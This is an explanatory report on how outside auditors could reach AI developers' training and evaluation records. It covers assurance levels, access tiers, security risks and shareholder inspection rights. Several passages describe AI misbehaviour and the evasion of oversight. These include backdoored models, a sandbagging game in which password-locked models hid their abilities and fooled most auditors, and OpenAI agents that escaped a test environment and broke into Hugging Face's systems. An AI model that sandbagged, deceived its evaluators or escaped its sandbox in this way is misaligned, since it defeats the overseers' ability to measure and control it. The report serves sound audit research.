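# How outside auditors can gain access to AI developers' training and evaluation records

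## What auditors want to see and what counts as access

In an AI audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check an AI developer's claims or practices against evidence or a standard. The audits discussed here concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the best performance of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Developers usually publish a summary of their safety testing when they release such a model, but they keep the underlying records inside the company, and outside auditors have no general right to see them. An auditor therefore needs an access route, meaning a legal or commercial basis for seeing records, such as a shareholding, a board seat, a contract, a position inside the company or a statute. The value of a route depends first on which records it lets the auditor see.

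### How developers make a model, and the records they keep

To prepare training data, the developer gathers text, code and images, filters them, removes duplicates and mixes the sources in chosen proportions. The developer can document this work in a data inventory. Some inventories only list sources and quantities, while others let auditors search the data itself, which is far more useful.

In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. The run settings record choices such as the model's size, the data mix and the size of each adjustment. Compute logs record which chips worked on which job and for how long. Engineers also save the weights at intervals, partly so they can resume training after a crash, and each saved version is called a checkpoint.

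Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. Staff train the model further on example conversations, then have it attempt tasks while human raters, another model or an automatic checker score each attempt. The software uses these scores, called reward signals, to adjust the model's weights so that it produces more of what scored well. An auditor who wants to know which behaviour the developer actually encouraged would look at the reward signals before reading the company's statement of intended behaviour. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, describes post-training as a growing source of capability gains. An audit that covers only the original dataset will therefore miss more and more of what shaped the model.

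To produce evaluation records, a tester gives a particular checkpoint questions or tasks, then saves and scores the replies. In automated testing no person judges the individual answers, and a language model often does the scoring (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). A usable log therefore includes the questions, the instructions and tools the model received, the full transcript, the score, the scorer's own output and the identity of the checkpoint. It also includes discarded runs. Some runs are discarded because a server crashed or somebody mistyped a setting, but others may be discarded because the score was unwelcome, and a reader who sees only the published score cannot tell which.

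Before release, managers decide whether the model meets the company's safety policy, producing minutes, approvals and risk assessments. After release, the company produces monitoring logs and incident reports.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort the things an auditor might ask for into six groups:

- system access, such as querying the model, testing a version without its safeguards or examining its weights
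- system information, which includes training documentation, checkpoint histories, evaluation logs and compute records
- governance and process material, such as board minutes, decision logs and signed statements by management
- operational and contextual evidence, for instance from sitting in on meetings or following a piece of work from start to finish
- external feedback, including user complaints and letters from outside researchers
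- public information.

Most training and evaluation records fall under system information, which is distinct from system access. In public discussion, "access" often means only system access. An auditor with unlimited queries to a finished model still cannot read the list of what went into it.

Depth varies within each kind of record too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades what a developer might disclose. For training data, the shallowest grade is a list of excluded topics and sources, and the deepest includes controlled querying of the datasets. For internal testing, disclosure ranges from yes-or-no assurances to full reports and transcripts. A formal assurance of this kind, in which the developer vouches for a fact the auditor has not independently established, is called an attestation. OpenAI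 once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than no statement, since a false attestation could later harm OpenAI, but METR learned nothing from it about how OpenAI had run its tests.

Developers have reason to hesitate before granting the deeper grades of access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that technical information such as logs and code supports better assurance but carries a higher security risk. They were writing about internal auditors, who report to the company's own board, and a company has more reason to worry about outsiders.

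### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 12% of a set of virology questions correctly. Asking the model those questions is evaluation, while confirming that the company's own run on the checkpoint it named produced 12% is verification. An audit may use both, and it also examines activities and records to see whether the developer followed its own policy or an outside standard.

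Definitions of "audit" differ on whether it must involve non-public information. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) follows a recent book in defining an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of claims, expectations or standards. That definition does not mention confidential material, so it includes a researcher testing a public chatbot for bias. The narrower definition, which requires non-public information, fits training and evaluation records better because nobody can check them from outside.

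### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusion. At each higher level, auditors keep the access they had at the level below and gain more.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor typically receives | What can still escape | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
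|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions; control over some safety filters; attestations about training | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training and testing logs; subsets of training data; compute allocation records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
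| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

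The largest practical step is from Level 1 to Level 2. At Level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At Level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to catch negligence and cherry-picked results. Neither level reliably protects against a company that sets out to deceive. The paper recommends Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its heavily hedged cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a Level 1 engagement, $1 million or more for Level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

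The levels are a proposal by people with a stake in the idea. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the paper alongside AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Several co-authors work at organisations whose business is evaluating models. These interests don't make the scale wrong, but they are a reason for some caution, particularly about the readiness dates.

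### Seeing, copying, publishing and deciding

An agreement that promises an auditor "access" may grant any of four things and withhold the rest.

An auditor may be allowed to read a record, perhaps on a company laptop in a supervised room, but not to copy it. Taking a copy away lets the auditor rerun the analysis, consult a second expert and keep the evidence after a disagreement with the company. Many of the protections that Brundage and colleagues borrow from other industries, such as monitored devices and work on company premises, suit read-only access. This arrangement is often fair, but it leaves the auditor with notes instead of evidence if somebody later disputes the finding.

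Permission to publish is separate from access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, drawing on a contract its reporters had seen, says some contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A milder term lets the developer redact specified information before the auditor publishes. Evaluators also have reasons to withhold some information. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours the greatest possible transparency by default, but the UK AI Security Institute's summary of it notes an exception for sensitive test material. Publishing that material could help someone misuse it, and could also make the test unreliable if the questions end up in later models' training data.

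Control is the power to decide or block a company's actions through votes, appointments or vetoes. Reading every log doesn't give an auditor that power, and a director can vote on a release after seeing only a slide deck. Diakopoulos makes the related point that others must act on the information audits produce. Auditors still have some influence, however. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do, and investors or regulators may respond to that.

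An information right is an enforceable entitlement to receive or inspect specified company information. It is stronger than relying on the company's goodwill but weaker than controlling the company. The right covers only the information specified, so a right to annual accounts does not entitle the holder to a test transcript. A right to inspect information, unlike a right to receive it, may not allow the holder to take a copy.

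In a 2026 inquiry, outside researchers could see records but had much less freedom to test and publish. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the parties had agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

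### One claim and three records

For a published test score to be meaningful, readers need to believe at least that the developer released the same version of the model it tested and that the test questions were not in the training data. To check a developer's claim that both are true, an auditor needs checkpoint identifiers, a searchable training-data inventory, and complete evaluation logs that include discarded runs.

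Checkpoint identifiers help an auditor check whether the model a developer tested is the one it released. The developer can compute a hash, a short string derived from the file of weights, for the checkpoint it tested and again for the one it serves to customers. If the strings match, the weights are the same for all practical purposes. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as engineers compressing the model before release, but the auditor would then want the record of that conversion and fresh tests on the compressed version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a testing period of 20 business days that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the released one. Matching hashes do not rule out changes to the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt (the standing instructions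 a developer gives the model) can change behaviour even when the weights are the same.

The auditor uses the inventory to check whether the training data contained the test questions. This means searching for each question, first word for word and then for close paraphrases and translations, because a model can benefit from a reworded question almost as much as from the original. The search has to cover post-training data as well. A list of sources is not enough, because an entry such as "public web pages" doesn't show whether any of those pages contained the test. Typing secret questions into the developer's search tool reveals them to the developer, so the parties can use a tool that hides the queries, or the auditor can search with questions it is willing to stop using afterwards.

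Complete logs help auditors detect whether a developer has reported only its most favorable results. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 test questions correctly, its scores on separate runs will average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A developer that runs the test ten times and reports the best result will, on average, report about 58. That score is misleading even though every answer in the run is genuine. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer has an incentive to report the lowest score instead. The auditor therefore needs to know how many runs there were, which checkpoint was used for each, and why any were discarded.

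Each record can reveal problems that the others miss. For example, the logs may be flawless but describe the wrong checkpoint, or the checkpoint may match but have memorised the answers. On the assurance scale, Level 1 would mostly give auditors attestations on these points, and Level 2 would give them samples. A full inventory and full logs look more like Level 3, which Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult at present. But their levels describe audits that cover much of a company's work, and a developer could give full access to these three records without opening anything else. This makes the example a reasonable test of any access route.

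### Five questions for any access route

1. What does the route reach? A right to board papers may bring a summary of test results and none of the three records in the example.

2. Who can enforce it? The answer should name a person or body and a remedy, such as a shareholder who can go to court or a regulator that can impose a fine. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes third-party assessments as something its member firms use where appropriate. An auditor cannot insist on a practice that the developer may drop.

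3. Does the auditor stay independent? Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge, and California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has called attention to the possible conflict of interest, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports. An auditor who owns shares has a different problem, because bad findings may cost the auditor money.

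4. What may the auditor publish? The terms should settle who has the last word on redactions, and whether the auditor may at least disclose that the developer made them.

5. Does control move? A route that brings votes or vetoes gives the auditor a share in the decisions under review, and it gives the developer a stronger reason to refuse. If control stays with the developer, somebody else has to be willing and able to act on what the auditor finds.

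## What access to records adds to an audit, and what it puts at risk

Auditors who ask for deep access usually argue that some faults in a model do not show in its outputs, that auditors can find those faults in internal information, and that no cheaper kind of testing would find them equally well. The evidence is good for the first claim and mixed for the second, and the third is true of some faults but not others. Even if all three are true, a developer may have good reasons to limit what outsiders see.

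### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms taken mostly from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or some of its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it (train it further). A variant, de facto white-box access, lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy the weights.

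Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, run settings, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. This roughly matches what Brundage and colleagues call system information, so most training and evaluation records fall under outside-the-box access.

Charnock and colleagues use a different classification, which combines model access and information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for a minor update and AL3 for a model with a step-change in capabilities. They treat testing time separately, and it is often short. For example, Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

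A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, uses the same three levels. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), counts training data as part of white-box access. But Cen and Alur say in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that white-box access typically excludes training data. A contract that promises "white-box access" should therefore list the records it covers.

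### Faults that do not show in outputs

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model accepts. Casper and colleagues give backdoors as one kind of fault that ordinary test sets miss. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, so an auditor who never types the trigger sees nothing wrong. Black-box testing also tests the model and the filters around it together, so if a dangerous request fails, the auditor may not know whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it.

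Auditors can also misread outputs even when they can see them clearly. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in documents. A public web forum had a page of TikZ drawings of animals. An auditor would need to look at the training data to tell whether the model had worked out how to draw a unicorn or had adapted a similar drawing.

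Cen and Alur defend black-box access as a necessary minimum, though they think auditors should have more. They argue that queries produce concrete evidence about the specific system being audited and work whatever its internal design. They also say the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong because it assumes the developer returns real answers from the model it sells, and a dishonest developer might not.

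### What the auditing games found

In an auditing game, one team of researchers trains a model with a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can check whether extra access helped, which is rarely possible in a real audit.

Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 game, run by Samuel Marks and others, in which a model had a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This result directly supports the second premise, but it doesn't show that the training data would have been enough without the weights.

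Auditors did worse in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. A red team prepared five models. It trained some to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and the rest were harmless. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to distract the auditors. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier games of this kind had not let the red team build harmless models to provoke false alarms.

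The auditors, called the blue team, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They misclassified most of the models in both rounds, though they did somewhat better in the second. Reading transcripts failed because the red team had taught the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. Detectors trained on the activations picked up a real sandbagger but also raised false alarms over the distracting habits. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance every time. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

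The researchers could not estimate how often such methods would work, because the game involved ten models and one blue team. Still, it is good evidence that auditors can have the weights and miss the fault. The blue team had no account of how the red team had trained the models. A genuine log of that training would have contained examples of poor answers without the password and good answers with it.

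A developer that plants a flaw on purpose also has a strong reason to falsify its training records, and checking that records are authentic is a separate problem. But Taylor and colleagues say sandbagging could also arise by accident, for instance when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability and only suppresses it. That developer has nothing to hide and may not have noticed the problem, so its training records would be worth reading.

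### When more queries can replace access

Developers sometimes accept that outputs have limits as evidence but argue that better testing would be enough. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that measures how far extra testing can make up for limited access.

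The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how far into the audited model a probe had access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, with size standing in for the auditor's computing power. Access started with the model's answer and moved back through its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. They ran each combination 64 times.

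| | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | Whether average predictions differ between two groups, and by how much | Whether the answer passed on by the developer really belongs to the query | Whether the model lied in its reply |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
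| Range of access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
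| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

For the fairness gap, the researchers measured the average error in the probe's estimate. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who can't see inside the model can compensate here by sending more queries.

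The results were different for swapped answers. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that a probe would score a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had, so more queries could not make up for the lack of access. Averaged over the different budgets, adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The total was roughly 0.69, which is better than guessing but still not reliable. Extra queries helped little beyond about 100 per model. The result also counts against the claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful. Cen worked on both the paper that makes that claim and this one.

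In lie detection, thirty times as much data came close to replacing access to one hidden layer. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it was 0.98. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for probes that saw no hidden layers and about 0.06 for probes that did. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

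These averages hide large differences between models. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model where more data could make up for missing hidden layers. A rule that set one level of access for every model would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

The scores also fell sharply on kinds of lies the probes had not been trained on, which matters because real auditors seldom know in advance what kind of lie they are looking for. The researchers trained the probes on cases where a model was instructed to deceive, then tested them on other cases, such as a model denying that it knew an answer because the user had said they meant harm. With the most data and full access, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type of lie, in which a model picks a different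 answer from its usual one when the user's intentions look harmful, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. More data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, and for some lies more access did too.

The experiment has other limits. The classifiers took five inputs each, and the paper's charts show the best of the 64 runs, which makes the results look better than they typically were. More importantly, Goyal and colleagues varied access to model internals and did not test access to documents, logs or training data, which they suggest as extensions of the method.

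Nobody has measured how many queries to a model would give an auditor as much information as a test log. But no number of queries could recover a discarded test run or a warning that managers read and overruled, because these are part of what the developer did and the finished model doesn't preserve them. Queries can suggest that the training data was contaminated with test questions, for example if the model does well on a test's published wording and badly on a paraphrase, but only the data can settle the question. The case for access to records is therefore strongest when an audit concerns the developer's conduct, and more testing may serve just as well when it concerns the model's average behaviour.

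### What developers stand to lose

The most obvious risk is that trade secrets could leak. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor that learned a developer's methods could save a lot of money. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

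Stolen weights would be worse, since the thief would have the model itself. Training data can contain personal material from a company's other services, and data protection law may restrict its transfer. Some findings, such as a list of ways past a model's safety filters, would also be useful to an attacker, as would access to a version of the model without safeguards.

Bucknall and colleagues also mention that developers may keep training data secret to help defend themselves against copyright claims. This motive deserves less sympathy, and better security will not reassure a company that is worried about what an honest auditor would find.

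The RUSI taskforce tried to sort these risks by type of access. It held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts. Google supported the project. The taskforce gave a "high" rating when the access is a main mechanism for the threat and an attack would be much harder without it. The table shows some of its results.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
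|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing model internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access overall, and queries and evaluation results as the least risky. They call these ratings indicative, and the ratings rest on expert judgement rather than counts of incidents. They still help show that, although a developer may reasonably refuse access to its weights, this is no reason to withhold its test logs, which don't contain the weights. Training data is more sensitive than test logs because a competitor could learn from it how the developer built the model.

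There is little public evidence of auditors causing serious leaks. Many of the taskforce's examples, such as the former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing AI trade secrets, do not involve auditors. The closest case dates from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Meta could no longer control the copies it had given them, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

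### How well the safeguards work

A fairly simple way to protect weights is not to give the auditor a copy. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which auditors can run their analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, can hide data even from the people operating the machine. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools like these still need to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale. But much of the protection does not require such tools, since an ordinary locked-down server would have prevented researchers from taking copies of LLaMA.

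A developer can protect documents well by lending the auditor a company laptop with copying disabled or by setting aside an on-site reading room. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and staff screening among the measures other industries routinely use. A reading room keeps auditors from taking files, but they can still remember what they read, so it protects a dataset much better than a clever idea.

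Need-to-know rules deal with part of that gap. For example, an auditor confirming a published test score doesn't need to see the training method. Hurel and colleagues also recommend accounts that expire automatically, because intruders can use forgotten ones. They list differential privacy as a guard against someone rebuilding the model from know-how. This technique adds statistical noise so that results reveal very little about any single record, including a customer's. It suits an auditor who wants general facts about the data, but not one searching for a particular test question, because the noise is meant to hide that kind of detail.

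Disclosure rules matter more than locked rooms for handling hazardous findings. The taskforce proposes that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours, with legal protection for research done in good faith. The contract determines how much the developer may then remove from a public report.

Contracts can also make an auditor liable for leaks. Liability encourages auditors to be careful, but compensation can't undo a leak, and a small non-profit could never cover the cost of a stolen frontier model. If developers insisted on unlimited liability, probably only large firms could afford to audit them. The taskforce's proposal to check an evaluator's security before granting access seems more useful.

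All of this takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate burden on developers. They suggest appointing one person to handle the evaluators' requests.

### METR's security record

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has described its confidentiality precautions in unusual detail (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on that evaluation can generate or see the model's replies. New staff practise answering awkward questions and learn that denying METR has access to a model can reveal information, because people will notice when the denials stop.

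Under the policy, METR staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. Outside official statements, they should also avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a given capability. The public may therefore not hear from the people best placed to correct a misleading boast.

In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's software silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets a program use a model. The agent gave it, and over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000 on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests and because the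 developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill.

In early May, after a tip-off, METR saw attackers making heavy use of AI agents to probe its public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a bug that allowed queries to a database behind its public transcript viewer. The database contained some material from sensitive models, though it was supposed to hold nothing sensitive. METR took the service down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually reported. METR says it has seen no evidence that the attackers found the bug or reached any non-public data.

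This account comes from METR, which showed the text to several AI companies before publication but also hired outside consultants, who validated its findings on the March incident. The need-to-know rules worked in March, since the researcher had no secrets that could leak, but failed in May because someone had put sensitive data in the wrong place. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems and hired a head of security.

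Developers can fairly cite the May incident when they refuse to let evaluators take records away. It doesn't justify refusing to let evaluators read the records on company premises, because that would not have involved METR's database.

### When the developer can see the auditor's tests

Auditors have secrets to protect too. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between the information each side wants to keep private and the information it requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem arises when each side requires some of the information the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need training details that the developer wants to hide. The developer may want to monitor the evaluator for security reasons, which may reveal test questions that the evaluator wants to hide.

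A developer that sees the auditor's questions might train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, or improve the score the auditor measures without fixing the underlying weakness. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own computers.

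Some developers promise certain customers not to keep any record of their queries. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. When the organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 model through the company's systems, they withheld their most secret questions and used a "semi-private" set that they could risk exposing.

Several safeguards that protect developers make this problem worse, because session logs, company laptops and reviews of query patterns let the developer watch the auditor at work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, but developers would have to give up some control to a body that both sides trusted. They also discuss secure enclaves, but an early demonstration could run only a standard set of test questions, and it revealed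 the model's architecture to the evaluator. As of 2025, they knew of no work on a cryptographic proof that a developer was not logging an evaluator's queries.

Letting developers see the tests could help evaluators. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of that help by sharing more information about the model, without seeing the tests. This would take the evaluators more time, since they might have to rediscover things the developer already knew, but it would leave them more independent.

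Reading records exposes much less of an auditor's method than running secret tests. The developer has already written the logs, so the auditor reveals only which ones it asks for. It can hide even its specific interest by asking for every log from a given period, not just those from the run it suspects.

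## Buying a minority stake

Owning even a single share of a company brings some legal right to inspect its records. An auditor, or a funder who wants to help auditors, could therefore buy a small stake in an AI developer to find out how it trained and tested its models. This works only if the shareholder's information rights cover training and evaluation records, the shareholder is free to show those records to an auditor, and owning the stake doesn't bias the findings. The rights rarely cover training and evaluation records, and the plan usually fails for that reason.

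### What any shareholder may inspect

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss's law article on how AI companies divide up control, states that US startups typically organise as Delaware corporations. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. Under section 220 of the Delaware Code, any shareholder may inspect and copy a company's "books and records" for a proper purpose. The section sets no minimum holding, and people who own their shares through a broker or other nominee also qualify.

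The shareholder sends the company a written demand under oath, describing the purpose and the records wanted. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to order the inspection. This is a strength of buying a stake, because many auditors cannot go to court when a developer refuses them access.

The weakness is in what counts as books and records. Delaware courts had once limited inspection to formal documents such as board minutes, but they gradually extended it to emails, as the law firm Cooley (2025) describes. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right again. Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), notes that the amendment applies to demands made after 17 February of that year. Books and records now means only:

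- the company's certificate of incorporation and bylaws
- minutes of shareholder meetings, general communications to shareholders and annual financial statements, all for the past three years
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of what the board and committees did
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took
- certain agreements with shareholders, and the questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence.

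The list leaves out training logs, datasets and test transcripts, but it includes a slide deck on test results if directors used it when approving a model's release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and a shareholder with a proper purpose could ask for that committee's minutes. If managers brief the committee on a worrying test and the committee decides nothing, the company could argue that the briefing papers fall outside the list because they were not provided "in connection with actions" by the committee.

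Board papers can still be useful to an auditor. If a developer publishes a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities but the committee's slides show a higher one, the auditor has good reason to suspect the published score, even without seeing any logs. If the scores match, the auditor learns only that managers gave the directors and the public the same score.

The shareholder must also have a proper purpose, which the statute defines as one reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder. Somebody who suspects that directors exposed the company to lawsuits by ignoring safety warnings has a plausible case, and a stronger one than somebody who bought one share to study AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, so its shareholders might argue that safety is part of their interest. A court would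 have to decide whether that is enough. Even if the shareholder's purpose qualifies, the company may redact anything not specifically related to it.

The amendment left two ways to reach other records. If a company has no board minutes, for example, the court may order it to produce whatever serves the same function. The court may also order the company to produce other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential. Cooley asks whether courts will apply this second exception so broadly that the general limit on records no longer matters. That seems unlikely for test logs, because the shareholder has to prove that specific records are essential before reading them, while an auditor often wants the logs because nobody outside the company knows what they contain. A leaked document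 or a whistleblower could provide the needed evidence, but an auditor can't count on having either.

*Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) says that later court decisions have kept the inspection right useful to shareholders, but that companies with thorough and consistent board records can benefit from the new limits. A developer that keeps such records could therefore meet a demand in full by handing over only its board minutes.

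A shareholder who is already suing the company can seek records through the lawsuit like any other litigant. The records could include test logs, but the shareholder needs a legal claim, and the developer may release the model long before the case ends.

### What larger investors can negotiate

Investors who put large sums into a private company usually want more rights than the statute gives them, so they sign an investor rights agreement. The terms vary, but some clauses are common.

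Only investors who hold more than a stated amount get the main rights. They typically receive annual and quarterly financial statements, and often a budget. They may also visit the company at reasonable times, examine its books and talk to its officers. In return, they promise to keep what they learn confidential and to use it only for monitoring their investment. The company can usually withhold trade secrets, and it can exclude competitors.

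Of the rights that can come with a minority stake, the right to visit is the most promising for an auditor, who could learn more from talking with the head of testing than from reading a year's balance sheets. But a right to examine "books" does not clearly cover a database of test transcripts, and a developer could call its training methods trade secrets. An independent evaluator does not compete with the developer, but if it also works for a rival, the developer will probably question whether the exclusion of competitors applies to it.

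An investor who wants training and evaluation records would therefore need a special clause that names them. Whether the developer agrees depends on how badly it wants the money. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) describes reported terms for Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was leading a $2 billion round, yet the deal would give Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. If the lead investor in a round that size accepts such terms, a small investor has little leverage to get an unusual clause.

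The example has limits. Investors told Garfinkle that such terms were rare, and that later rounds tend to restore ordinary ones if the company does badly. A founder who refuses to share control also might not mind sharing test logs. Developers' bargaining power changes as well. OpenAI cut its latest fundraising targets after investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). An investor would do best to make a special request when interest from other investors is weak.

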